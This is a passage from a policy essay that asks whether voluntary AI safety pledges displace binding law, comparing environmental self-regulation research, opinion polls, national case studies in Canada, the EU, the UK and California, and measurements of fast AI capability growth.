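The programme supplemented existing law, but later research found that participating companies received fewer inspections. If the agency was rewarding them for taking part, the programme displaced some enforcement of laws already in force, and votes in Congress would not have revealed it. AI companies face existing laws on consumer protection, product liability and competition, and a regulator could enforce these laws less strictly against a company that has signed the right pledges. *Regulation, Public Attitudes,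 and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) cites earlier research suggesting that regulators sometimes do the opposite and demand more from companies that advertise their green credentials.

Egorov and Harstad mention the case of Nestlé, which activists boycotted for years over its marketing of infant formula. The company made no credible voluntary changes. Governments then intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned Nestlé's promotion of breast-milk substitutes and feeding bottles. India might have banned the promotions even if Nestlé had made a credible pledge.

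In all these cases, the absence of a law may have led to the voluntary programme, rather than the other way round. Dana and Nadler note that activists in the United States often turn to companies because Congress is so slow. Egorov and Harstad regard their model as consistent with the United States having more self-regulation and Europe more public regulation, but this pattern would also appear if American activists had given up on Congress.

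### Programmes that increase the demand for law

Dana and Nadler's own research is the main evidence against a general rule that voluntary programmes displace law. In two studies, they asked how people react when a company adopts a politically disputed practice, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens or wood from sustainable forests. People might conclude that companies are already dealing with the problem and no law is needed, or they might notice the problem for the first time and want a law that makes every company do the same. Dana and Nadler found that such announcements can increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. They suggest legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

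This is more compatible with the findings of Malhotra and colleagues than it may seem. Malhotra's team found the largest losses of support when a whole industry had joined, which left no holdouts for a law to regulate. If a few well-known companies stop using eggs from caged hens, people learn that businesses can operate that way, and most of the industry still has to change. Voluntary action by a few leading companies may therefore help a bill that would have failed if the whole industry had acted.

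The rule about campaign costs can accommodate this, because a pledge can make a law easier to get even though it always reduces what is left to gain from one. In the even-chance example, the pledge reduced the value of campaigning from 50 to 25, below its cost of 30. Suppose the pledge also shows legislators that the practice is affordable, and so raises the chance of passing a law from 50% to 70%. Campaigning is then worth 0.7 × 50 = 35, and the campaign goes ahead. It also goes ahead if the chance stays at 50% but the pledge gives campaigners a ready-made text that reduces their costs from 30 to 20.

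Companies that opposed regulation can also come to support it. Egorov and Harstad cite a model by Lyon and Salant in which activists force one company to reduce its pollution so that it will then support regulation of the others. An AI company that already pays for outside tests could favour a testing law for the same reason. Its support could be sincere and still lead to rules that disadvantage smaller competitors.

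### The breadth of AI pledges

If AI works like the environmental issues, a pledge should reduce support for a law most when every important developer signs it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September 2026 accord, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so both pledges should have less effect.

The share of the industry that has joined the accord depends on which companies are counted. A supporter could say that the accord covers all the leading American developers of frontier models, and that Amazon and Microsoft matter mainly as cloud companies. By that count everyone has joined, and the accord should reduce support for a law as much as any pledge can. An opponent could add the Chinese developers, Mistral and a dozen start-ups, and say that most of the industry is missing. Participants in the environmental experiments were told what share of companies had joined,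 but in AI politics each side will give its own figure, which most voters will never check.

Holdouts should also worry people more in AI than in plastic packaging. If 95% of food companies stop using plastic, most of the plastic is gone, but one careless AI developer might be enough for a disaster even if 95% of developers guard against helping someone make a biological weapon. So a well-informed official should want a law almost as much at 95% participation as at 50%.

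Participation can also shrink. Rost points out that the Seoul participants selected themselves and that competition erodes their commitments, because when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A pledge that displaced a law at full participation could lose members within a year, and support for the law might then return. The bill itself might not return as quickly, since campaigners would have to rebuild a coalition and find time on the legislative calendar.

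### What the public says about AI rules

Opinion polls give little sign that pledges have satisfied Americans. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 65% said the government should require reviews of the most capable AI models, while 22% preferred to leave reviews voluntary, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%. Respondents overall also preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies, by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, and it recruited respondents from online panels that anyone can join. But it published its full question wording and says it set most policy options against their strongest objections.

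An earlier poll for the same group came a few weeks after the first White House pledge. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 56% supported a federal agency for the job while 14% did not. The preference for government regulation remained three years and several pledges later, but the polls' questions differ too much to show whether it has grown or shrunk.

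Distrust of the companies' motives may limit how much a pledge can achieve. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, also from June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies themselves propose. About 43% thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public, and 15% thought the motives were evenly mixed. The remaining third were unsure. The question was about proposed laws, and people may judge voluntary promises more or less favourably. Another Verasight report found that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge a model's safety.

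The public's preference for government control looks weaker in a more careful study. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which one they preferred. The proposals' features varied at random, including whether government or technology companies would be in charge. This design, called a conjoint experiment, isolates the effect of each feature.

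Making a proposal prioritise safety over innovation raised its chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. Putting government in charge raised it by only about a quarter as much. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred companies to government, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries combined had no clear preference. Even the less popular options, including control by companies, scored above the midpoint when people rated proposals one at a time. Many people would evidently accept self-regulation if it seemed to make AI safer, so a pledge that promised a lot of safety might satisfy more of them than one would expect from the 65% to 22% result.

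None of these studies shows whether pledges reduce support for law. People can prefer required review to voluntary review by a wide margin and still care less about getting it once voluntary review exists. Such a drop in concern would matter to a politician deciding which bills to spend time on, but a poll that asks people to choose between the two can't measure it.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38% chose the ban when the alternative was allowing them with mandatory safeguards. This hints that a milder option can reduce support for a stricter one, although the milder option here was also a law. A voluntary pledge might reduce support for a law in the same way, or by much less, given what people think of the companies making it.

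Researchers could test whether AI pledges reduce support for a law by telling one group about a pledge, telling another group nothing, and then asking both whether they support the law. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would be cheap to run, and researchers could tell different groups that half, three-quarters or all of the leading developers had signed. Surveying officials and legislative staff would be more informative than surveying the public, because officials and staff decide what happens to a bill.

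Until then, the best guide is the research on environmental programmes. It suggests that a pledge signed by every important developer would somewhat reduce support for a bill among voters and officials, and that a pledge with visible holdouts would reduce it less. Distrust of AI companies might weaken the effect in both cases. Nobody knows how large the drop would be, but even a 10-point drop would leave required review well ahead in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Displacement in the United States would then be more likely to occur among legislators who were already undecided than in public opinion.

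### Pledges with penalties

Laws, like unenforceable pledges, can be badly designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use, both of which invest in safety. In some cases, a legal minimum below the level of safety they would have reached on their own causes the general developer to invest less, and the final product only just meets the minimum. A suitable minimum can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because each can then count on the other to do its share.

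If a pledge requires less than careful companies already do, copying it into law could give those companies permission to do less. Campaigners who drop a strong bill to get a weak pledge enacted quickly could therefore lose both the bill and some of the precautions companies already take.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) examines agreements that developers can choose whether to join but that bind them once they do. It models developers racing to dominate a market, who can either act safely or take risks to get ahead. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through the population. An authority that punishes everyone who takes risks, regardless of circumstances, can produce outcomes that society doesn't want, which the paper treats as over-regulation. Under the voluntary agreements, only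 developers who commit to act safely and then break that commitment face a penalty, imposed by either an institution or the other developers. In the short races that the paper covers, these commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario.

In this model, a company that breaks its pledge loses money or position, whereas breaking the White House or Seoul pledges carries no such penalty. A legislature could add one with a short law that fines companies for breaking their own published safety commitments but lets them choose what to commit to. That would avoid writing technical standards into statute, and pledges would then create demand for a law instead of reducing it.

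But fines for broken promises would give developers a reason to promise less, or to qualify their promises with phrases such as "as appropriate". A developer could also refuse to sign, and a law that only punishes broken promises would not apply to it. Other developers could punish a broken promise without any law, for example by expelling the offender from an industry standards body, but expulsion is a small punishment for a company that was already thinking of leaving.

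## Pledges made where no binding law was in prospect

A pledge can displace a law only if the law had some chance of passing. In several places where AI companies have made safety promises, no legislature was close to acting, so a defender of the pledges can say that there was no law for them to displace. If so, this weakens premise 4. Carbon removal became popular when many governments had at least begun to cut emissions, and that difference could make the comparison invalid.

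### The vacuum-filling objection

Whether a pledge displaces a law depends on what would have happened without the pledge. If Congress would have passed no AI law in 2023 even without the White House pledge, the pledge displaced no legislation, however vague its promises were. Likewise, a pledge displaces nothing when campaigning for a law was never worthwhile.

A pledge that displaces no law may also achieve very little. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose. The scores also don't show which practices companies adopted because of the pledge, and the researchers recommend that signatories report what they changed.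 Where no law was coming, the pledge's value is whatever it added to the companies' existing practice, which may be close to nothing but is not a loss.

### Three replies

A pledge can help to create the situation in which no binding law is in prospect. An official who might have drafted a bill hears that the companies have agreed to outside tests, and works on something else. Years later, nobody can find a bill that the pledge weakened, because none was written.

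A pledge can be the reason no law was in prospect, but that explanation is too easy to use, since it could account for the absence of any law anywhere. It needs evidence, such as an abandoned draft or a ministry timetable that slipped after the companies signed. Wildeford thinks voluntary trials help show that a rule is workable, so a pledge might instead lead to a bill that nobody would otherwise have written.

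Another reply is that if companies made pledges to avoid regulation, they must have thought regulation was possible, and their lobbyists probably know more about a bill's chances than most outsiders do. But the chance they feared may have been tiny. If a pledge costs a company $1 million and a law would cost it $500 million, the pledge pays for itself by reducing the chance of the law by just 0.2 percentage points. Companies also make pledges for reasons unrelated to law, such as boycotts, as in Egorov and Harstad's model. An AI company may want to reassure its customers or staff, or to please a president.

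The third reply is that much climate mitigation was also only promised. Suppose a government has promised to cut 50 million tonnes of emissions but would really have cut 20 million. It then learns about carbon removal and cuts only 10 million. Removal has deterred 10 million tonnes of cuts, and the remaining 30 million tonnes of the shortfall would not have been cut anyway. It is therefore hard for climate researchers to know how much of its target a government would have met, just as it is hard for us to know whether a bill would have passed.

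The climate and AI cases therefore differ in degree, though the difference can be large, and the objection has to be judged separately in each jurisdiction. An emissions target has a number and a date, and by the time researchers defined mitigation deterrence in 2018, some governments had already closed coal plants and taxed carbon. In July 2023 the United States had no federal AI bill close to a vote. Canada and the European Union had bills under negotiation, so their baseline was much more like the climate one.

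### A test for individual cases

Three questions help to separate displacement from a mere absence of law:

1. Was a binding proposal live when the companies made the pledge, or when somebody proposed relying on one?
2. Did the pledge come before the proposal was weakened, delayed or dropped?
3. Did the people who made that decision cite the pledge as a reason?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, displacement is likely but not proven, since politicians sometimes cite a pledge to justify a decision they have already made, as the German government may have done with its energy tax in 1995. A no to the third question is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because a pledge can influence a minister who never mentions it. If the answer to the first question is no, the only remaining suspicion is that the pledge kept a law from being proposed.

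| Case | Live proposal? | Pledge came first? | Cited as a reason? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's 2023 code | Yes | Yes | No | Bill lapsed for other reasons; some delay is possible |
| EU codes of conduct, 2023 | Yes | Codes were the proposed replacement | Yes, as the alternative | Attempted displacement failed; a code became a way to comply with the law |
| UK summit pledges | Not at first | Yes | No known case | Proposal to convert them, then delay |
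| US federal pledge, 2023 | No bill near a vote | No bill to weaken | No | No visible effect on Congress; brief, partial conversion by executive order |
| California, SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Not in the veto message | No displacement shown |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No weakening traced to pledges | No | Conversion into law |

### Canada

Canada should be a good place to find displacement, because a bill was already before Parliament when the voluntary code of conduct appeared. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which reached committee in April 2023. That September the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI.

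Officials consistently presented the code as an interim measure before binding rules. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) describes it as a "critical bridge" to the time when the act would come into force. The industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), expected later regulations to cover similar issues, according to its *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told MPs that "the code is not regulation and the code will not be regulation", according to openparliament.ca, and added that companies that signed early would be well prepared when the rules arrived.

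ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a ministerial briefing from November 2024, prepared Champagne for a question about how the code was helping to reassure Canadians. The suggested reply was that companies could act immediately and that more than 30 organisations had signed. This comes closer to what critics of pledges fear, because the government was using a pledge to calm public worry, as premise 2 would predict. But in the same reply, Champagne was to tell Canadians that the act was still on its way.

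The act never became law because Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, which ended every unfinished bill, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The code did not cause the prorogation, though it might have slowed the bill enough to leave it unfinished. But C-27 had already moved slowly through Parliament for fifteen months before the code, and it also contained a major reform of privacy law, which gave legislators plenty of other things to argue about.

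The next government chose not to revive the bill as it stood. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. The Logic (2025) reported that he was still considering parts of the old act that month, and that he told a technology event Canada could not have "no regulation". A year later, the new national strategy contained no plans for AI-specific regulation. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) thought abandoning an act modelled on the EU's was justifiable, but found the lack of clear transparency requirements harder to understand. The strategy offered a voluntary certification programme and promised to work on transparency over time.

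In Canada, then, the answer to the first two questions is yes and the answer to the third is no. Solomon's stated reason was economic growth, which would have applied without the code. The code outlasted the law it was supposed to lead to. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 discussion paper from ISED, still lists the code among Canada's existing measures.

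Canada is still legislating on some uses of AI. Parliament recently passed measures against sexual deepfakes and AI-enabled election misinformation, and the government has proposed a privacy bill and an online safety bill that covers chatbots. A transparency law is also possible. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), Geist proposes making companies publish their safety policies and reports growing pressure for AI rules. In its consultation, which closed on 22 September 2026, the government asked where "existing market responses" are already adequate. If ministers decide against a transparency law because companies already label AI-generated content voluntarily, that would be a much clearer case of displacement than the code.

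### The European Union

The EU came close to replacing part of a law with a code. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act that would regulate all foundation models, the general models that other companies adapt for many uses. It then had to agree a final text with the member states.

That November, the governments of Italy, France and Germany (2023), in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, objected to "un-tested norms" for these models. They wanted developers to publish a document on each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, and to follow codes of conduct. The codes could draw on principles from the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers. No penalties would apply at first, but officials could study whether to introduce them if companies repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to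 correct the problem.

An unnamed parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). But the European Commission had already moved closer to the three governments' position. On 19 November, the Commission suggested a non-binding code as the only extra requirement for the most powerful models, and negotiators expected to work from that text, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*.

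The answer to the third question is most clearly yes in this case, because three governments said they wanted self-regulation in place of binding rules. It is less clear that the availability of a code changed their minds. They were worried about their own AI industries. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both of which opposed regulating foundation models, and the French finance minister had said "before regulating, we must innovate". Euractiv reported that France had been resisting any regulation of foundation models. The code may therefore have been a concession to the Parliament, in which case the three governments would have opposed the rules just as strongly if nobody had thought of a code.

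The attempt failed within three weeks. The deal reached in December required developers of models posing systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale, to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations got lighter transparency duties. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach had prevailed and noted that the codes would remain as a complement to the law. Member states approved the text in February 2024, according to Euronews (2024). It probably helped that the Parliament had already voted for binding rules and could refuse a deal without them, whereas a legislature that has only begun to discuss a bill has less of a position to defend.

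The code eventually appeared in July 2025 as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, weeks before the duties took effect. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too. Meta refused, saying that the code restricted innovation, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's page on the code.

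Meta is still bound by the law despite refusing to sign the code. Under the AI Act, developers of the riskiest models can use the code to show that they are meeting their legal duties, but the duties apply to all of them. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The code therefore differs from the White House and Seoul promises, because a company that declines to use it must still manage the risks.

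Some displacement could still happen in how the law is enforced. In its invitation to sign the code, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. If the code requires less than the act does, the AI Office might enforce only the lower standard. The office has had its powers for only four months, so there is no record yet to show whether it will.

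### The United Kingdom

Britain had no proposal for binding rules on frontier developers when it hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, or when it helped collect the Seoul commitments six months later. Two weeks after the first summit, the minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said Britain would not regulate AI in the short term because new rules could harm innovation, as TIME reported. The evidence up to that point bears out the objection that the pledges filled a gap rather than displacing law.

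Labour took office in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month repeated the aim more cautiously. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. So a law remained on the agenda after the pledges, which gave the new government something specific to put into it.

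No bill appeared in 2025. In February, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. In June, it reported that they wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. In 2026 the government was still collecting voluntary promises, including the Dumfries House Principles, and no law appears to have made the earlier pledges binding.

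No binding law was in prospect when the original pledges were made, but one was from July 2024. The pledges came before that law was delayed, but the reported reasons for the delay were American politics and copyright, and no minister is known to have said that the pledges made a law less urgent. The pledges may still have made it easier to wait. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, already has access to some of them by agreement, so ministers don't lose that access by postponing a law. This is a plausible reason for delay, and internal government papers might one day show whether anybody acted on it.

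### The United States

Congress had no AI safety bill close to a vote when the White House announced its pledge in July 2023. Senators were discussing broad frameworks. Wang and colleagues quote the administration as saying it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe".

Three months later, in October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used emergency production powers to make developers of very large models report their safety test results to the government. This turned part of the pledge into a legal duty, which is the opposite of displacement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, arguing that Biden's policies held back American AI. That argument did not depend on the pledges, and Congress had passed no law for them to weaken.

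California's legislature did consider a binding law, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The state could have sued them over serious violations. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, after the White House and Seoul pledges, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

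In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models did harm. Critics usually make that second objection to pledges. Newsom did not rely on the pledges, but Wiener used them to argue for the bill, saying that it only required the biggest developers to do what they had repeatedly promised. Companies that opposed the bill then had to explain why they objected to making those promises legally binding.

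OpenAI argued instead, in a letter to Wiener, that frontier AI safety should be a matter for federal law, at a time when no federal law was close. This resembles mitigation deterrence more than anything the companies said about their pledges does, because OpenAI used a law that might pass later as a reason to reject a bill that was ready. Newsom was not persuaded, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

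Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. Since January 2026 large frontier developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks of this kind, so SB 53 directly turns that pledge into law. It also covers large developers that do business in California but never signed the pledge. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, arguing that without such a law developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete.

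SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did. It doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and each company still sets its own risk thresholds. The sequence of events suggests that this was because of Newsom's veto of SB 1047, though a critic could say that the pledges led lawmakers to demand no more than companies had already promised. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener then needed a bill that the same governor would sign. The existing frameworks probably made transparency the easiest thing to agree on, but without them Wiener might have come back with an even weaker bill, or none. SB 53 also fines companies for breaking their promises, and as with any such fine, they may respond by promising less. Several had already loosened their frameworks.

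When companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, there was almost no prospect of a binding federal law, because the president opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked. That may change in 2027, since Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. The accord could therefore displace legislation in 2027, which it could not have done when it was signed. The third question will then be easy to check, because a president who vetoes a bill has to give Congress written reasons.

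## What rapid capability change does to the comparison

The September accord could delay a federal AI law that Congress might otherwise pass in 2027. Suppose the delay is two years. Climate researchers can estimate the harm from a two-year delay in cutting emissions, but the harm from delaying an AI law depends on which systems companies build in the meantime, and nobody knows that in advance.

### What a two-year delay costs

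Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so we can calculate how much each year of delay adds. If governments wait two years before adopting measures that would cut emissions by 1 gigatonne of carbon a year, the world emits 2 extra gigatonnes, which add about 0.003 °C at the middle estimate McLaren used. The second year of waiting adds about as much warming as the first, and the warming lasts for centuries unless somebody removes the carbon from the air.

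The harm from a year without an AI law can vary widely. If companies release nothing dangerous that year, or would have taken the same precautions anyway, the delay does no harm. If a company releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the law would have stopped the release, a delay of a few months could lead to thousands of deaths.

The pace of AI progress at least indicates how much could change during a delay. METR tracks it with the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the best models at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have improved faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue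 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, the horizon would become about 11 times as long at the slower pace and 64 times as long at the faster one.

Small errors in the doubling time compound over two years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a change of up to 10% in a four-month doubling time would turn 64-fold growth into anything from 44-fold to 102-fold.

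The numbers also cover a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because the original task set contained too few long tasks. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some of the capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

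The doublings also don't represent equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but AI capability has no unit like that.

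Harm also doesn't rise in proportion to capability, because it depends on who uses a model, how well its safeguards work and what defenders can do with the same model. A model that can finish software tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 to be low, despite sixteen months of progress since the 50-minute figure.

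If expected harm grew along with capability and doubled every four months, the second year without a law would bring eight times as much harm as the first. If it doubled every seven months, the second year would bring a little over three times as much. In the climate case, the second year of delay does as much damage as the first, so a pledge that extends the delay of an AI law from one year to two could do far more additional damage than the climate comparison suggests. It could also do no additional damage if safeguards improved as fast as the models.

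One type of AI harm does accumulate the way carbon does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A law passed later can't recall the copies, so every dangerous model released this way during a delay is a permanent addition, much like a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is nearly permanent.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

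METR has also measured the pace of improvement inside one company, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks instead of time horizons. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

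If that pace continued, a two-year delay would span as much progress as 3.8 years at the earlier rate. Including other developers' models lowers the estimated pace to 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

| Measure | Pace | What a two-year delay spans |
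|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, trend from 2019 | Doubles every seven months | 3.4 doublings, about 11-fold |
| Time horizon, recent trend | Doubles every four months | 6 doublings, 64-fold |
| Capability index, Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | 3.8 years of progress at the earlier rate |
| Capability index, all developers | 1.4 times the earlier rate | 2.8 years of progress at the earlier rate |

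The last two rows use a different scale from the first two, so they can't be converted into them. They also assume a constant pace, which may be too cautious. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

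Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. But researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so if labour and computing matter equally, their labour must have become four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

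That extrapolation uses a very simple model and a starting figure that could be as low as 1.1, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. But even a modest chance that it is right matters, because if it is, a law that arrived in 2029 would miss the whole period it was meant to govern.

Legislators would also find it hard to notice the acceleration themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. The case for acceleration depends on internal models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Climate policy doesn't have quite the same problem, because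 anyone can measure the carbon dioxide in the air.

### The argument that law is too slow

The best argument for self-regulation is that AI capabilities change quickly. A statute can take years to pass, and by then its technical definitions may no longer cover the risky models, whereas a company can rewrite its own rules in a week.

Ball (2025) makes the most developed version of this case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several laws and orders identified powerful models by a threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train them. Then companies began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main phase. These models were among the best in the world, but many of the thresholds would have missed them. A fixed threshold also starts to cover smaller companies as the frontier advances.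 Ball doubts that an agency could keep up, because governments are slow to adopt new technology and Congress often fails to fund the duties it creates. For example, the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has outdated computers despite bipartisan support.

The European record supports part of this. A little over three years passed between the European Parliament's vote for rules on foundation models and the day the AI Office could fine anyone for breaking them. Rost adds that the technical standards for other parts of the AI Act have repeatedly been late and that the final deadlines have now been extended to late 2027. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had appointed both national authorities that the act required by that August.

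But Ball is defending a system of private regulators licensed by a government commission, not pledges that companies write for themselves. Developers could choose to join a regulator, which would audit them every year. In return, they could not be sued under ordinary injury law when customers misused their models. If a regulator proved negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose that protection. A legislature would have to pass a law to set this up, and a pledge could delay that law as easily as any other.

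Laws can also leave room for change. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on a range of later modifications. Makers then need a new review only for changes outside that range. Rost considers this the regime's standout innovation. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice leave much of the technical detail to documents that can change without a new statute.

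Private rules are not always quicker to change than law. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second sixteen months later, in April 2025. California's SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047, although legislators had already spent much of 2024 on that earlier bill. Slowness is therefore a reason to avoid statutes that fix technical details, but a much weaker objection to law in general.

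### Which pledges the companies kept

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from rapid change. A promise is easy to keep while the danger it covers is still hypothetical. As models come closer to posing that danger, the promise becomes harder to keep, and the company that made it can rewrite it. If the critics are right, we should expect companies to keep the easy promises and loosen the others once they become burdensome.

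The 2023 White House commitments allow a rough test. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Weight security is expensive, and a stolen model is worth more as models improve, so rapid capability change should strain this promise the most.

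The pattern fits the critics' view, but the scores can't confirm it because they leave out whatever a company kept private. Many promises were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments. The scores are also old by the standards of AI. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, and at a four-month doubling time, almost six doublings have passed since then.

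### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks

The companies' own frameworks offer a better test, because each change has a date and usually a stated reason.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework asked for systematic tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, on which OpenAI had rated its earlier o1 model a "medium" risk. OpenAI also deleted the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, interpret the deletion as encouragement to release medium-risk models without extra safeguards. But OpenAI had released o1 with a "medium" rating under the old version, so the deletion probably changed the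 document more than the company's conduct.

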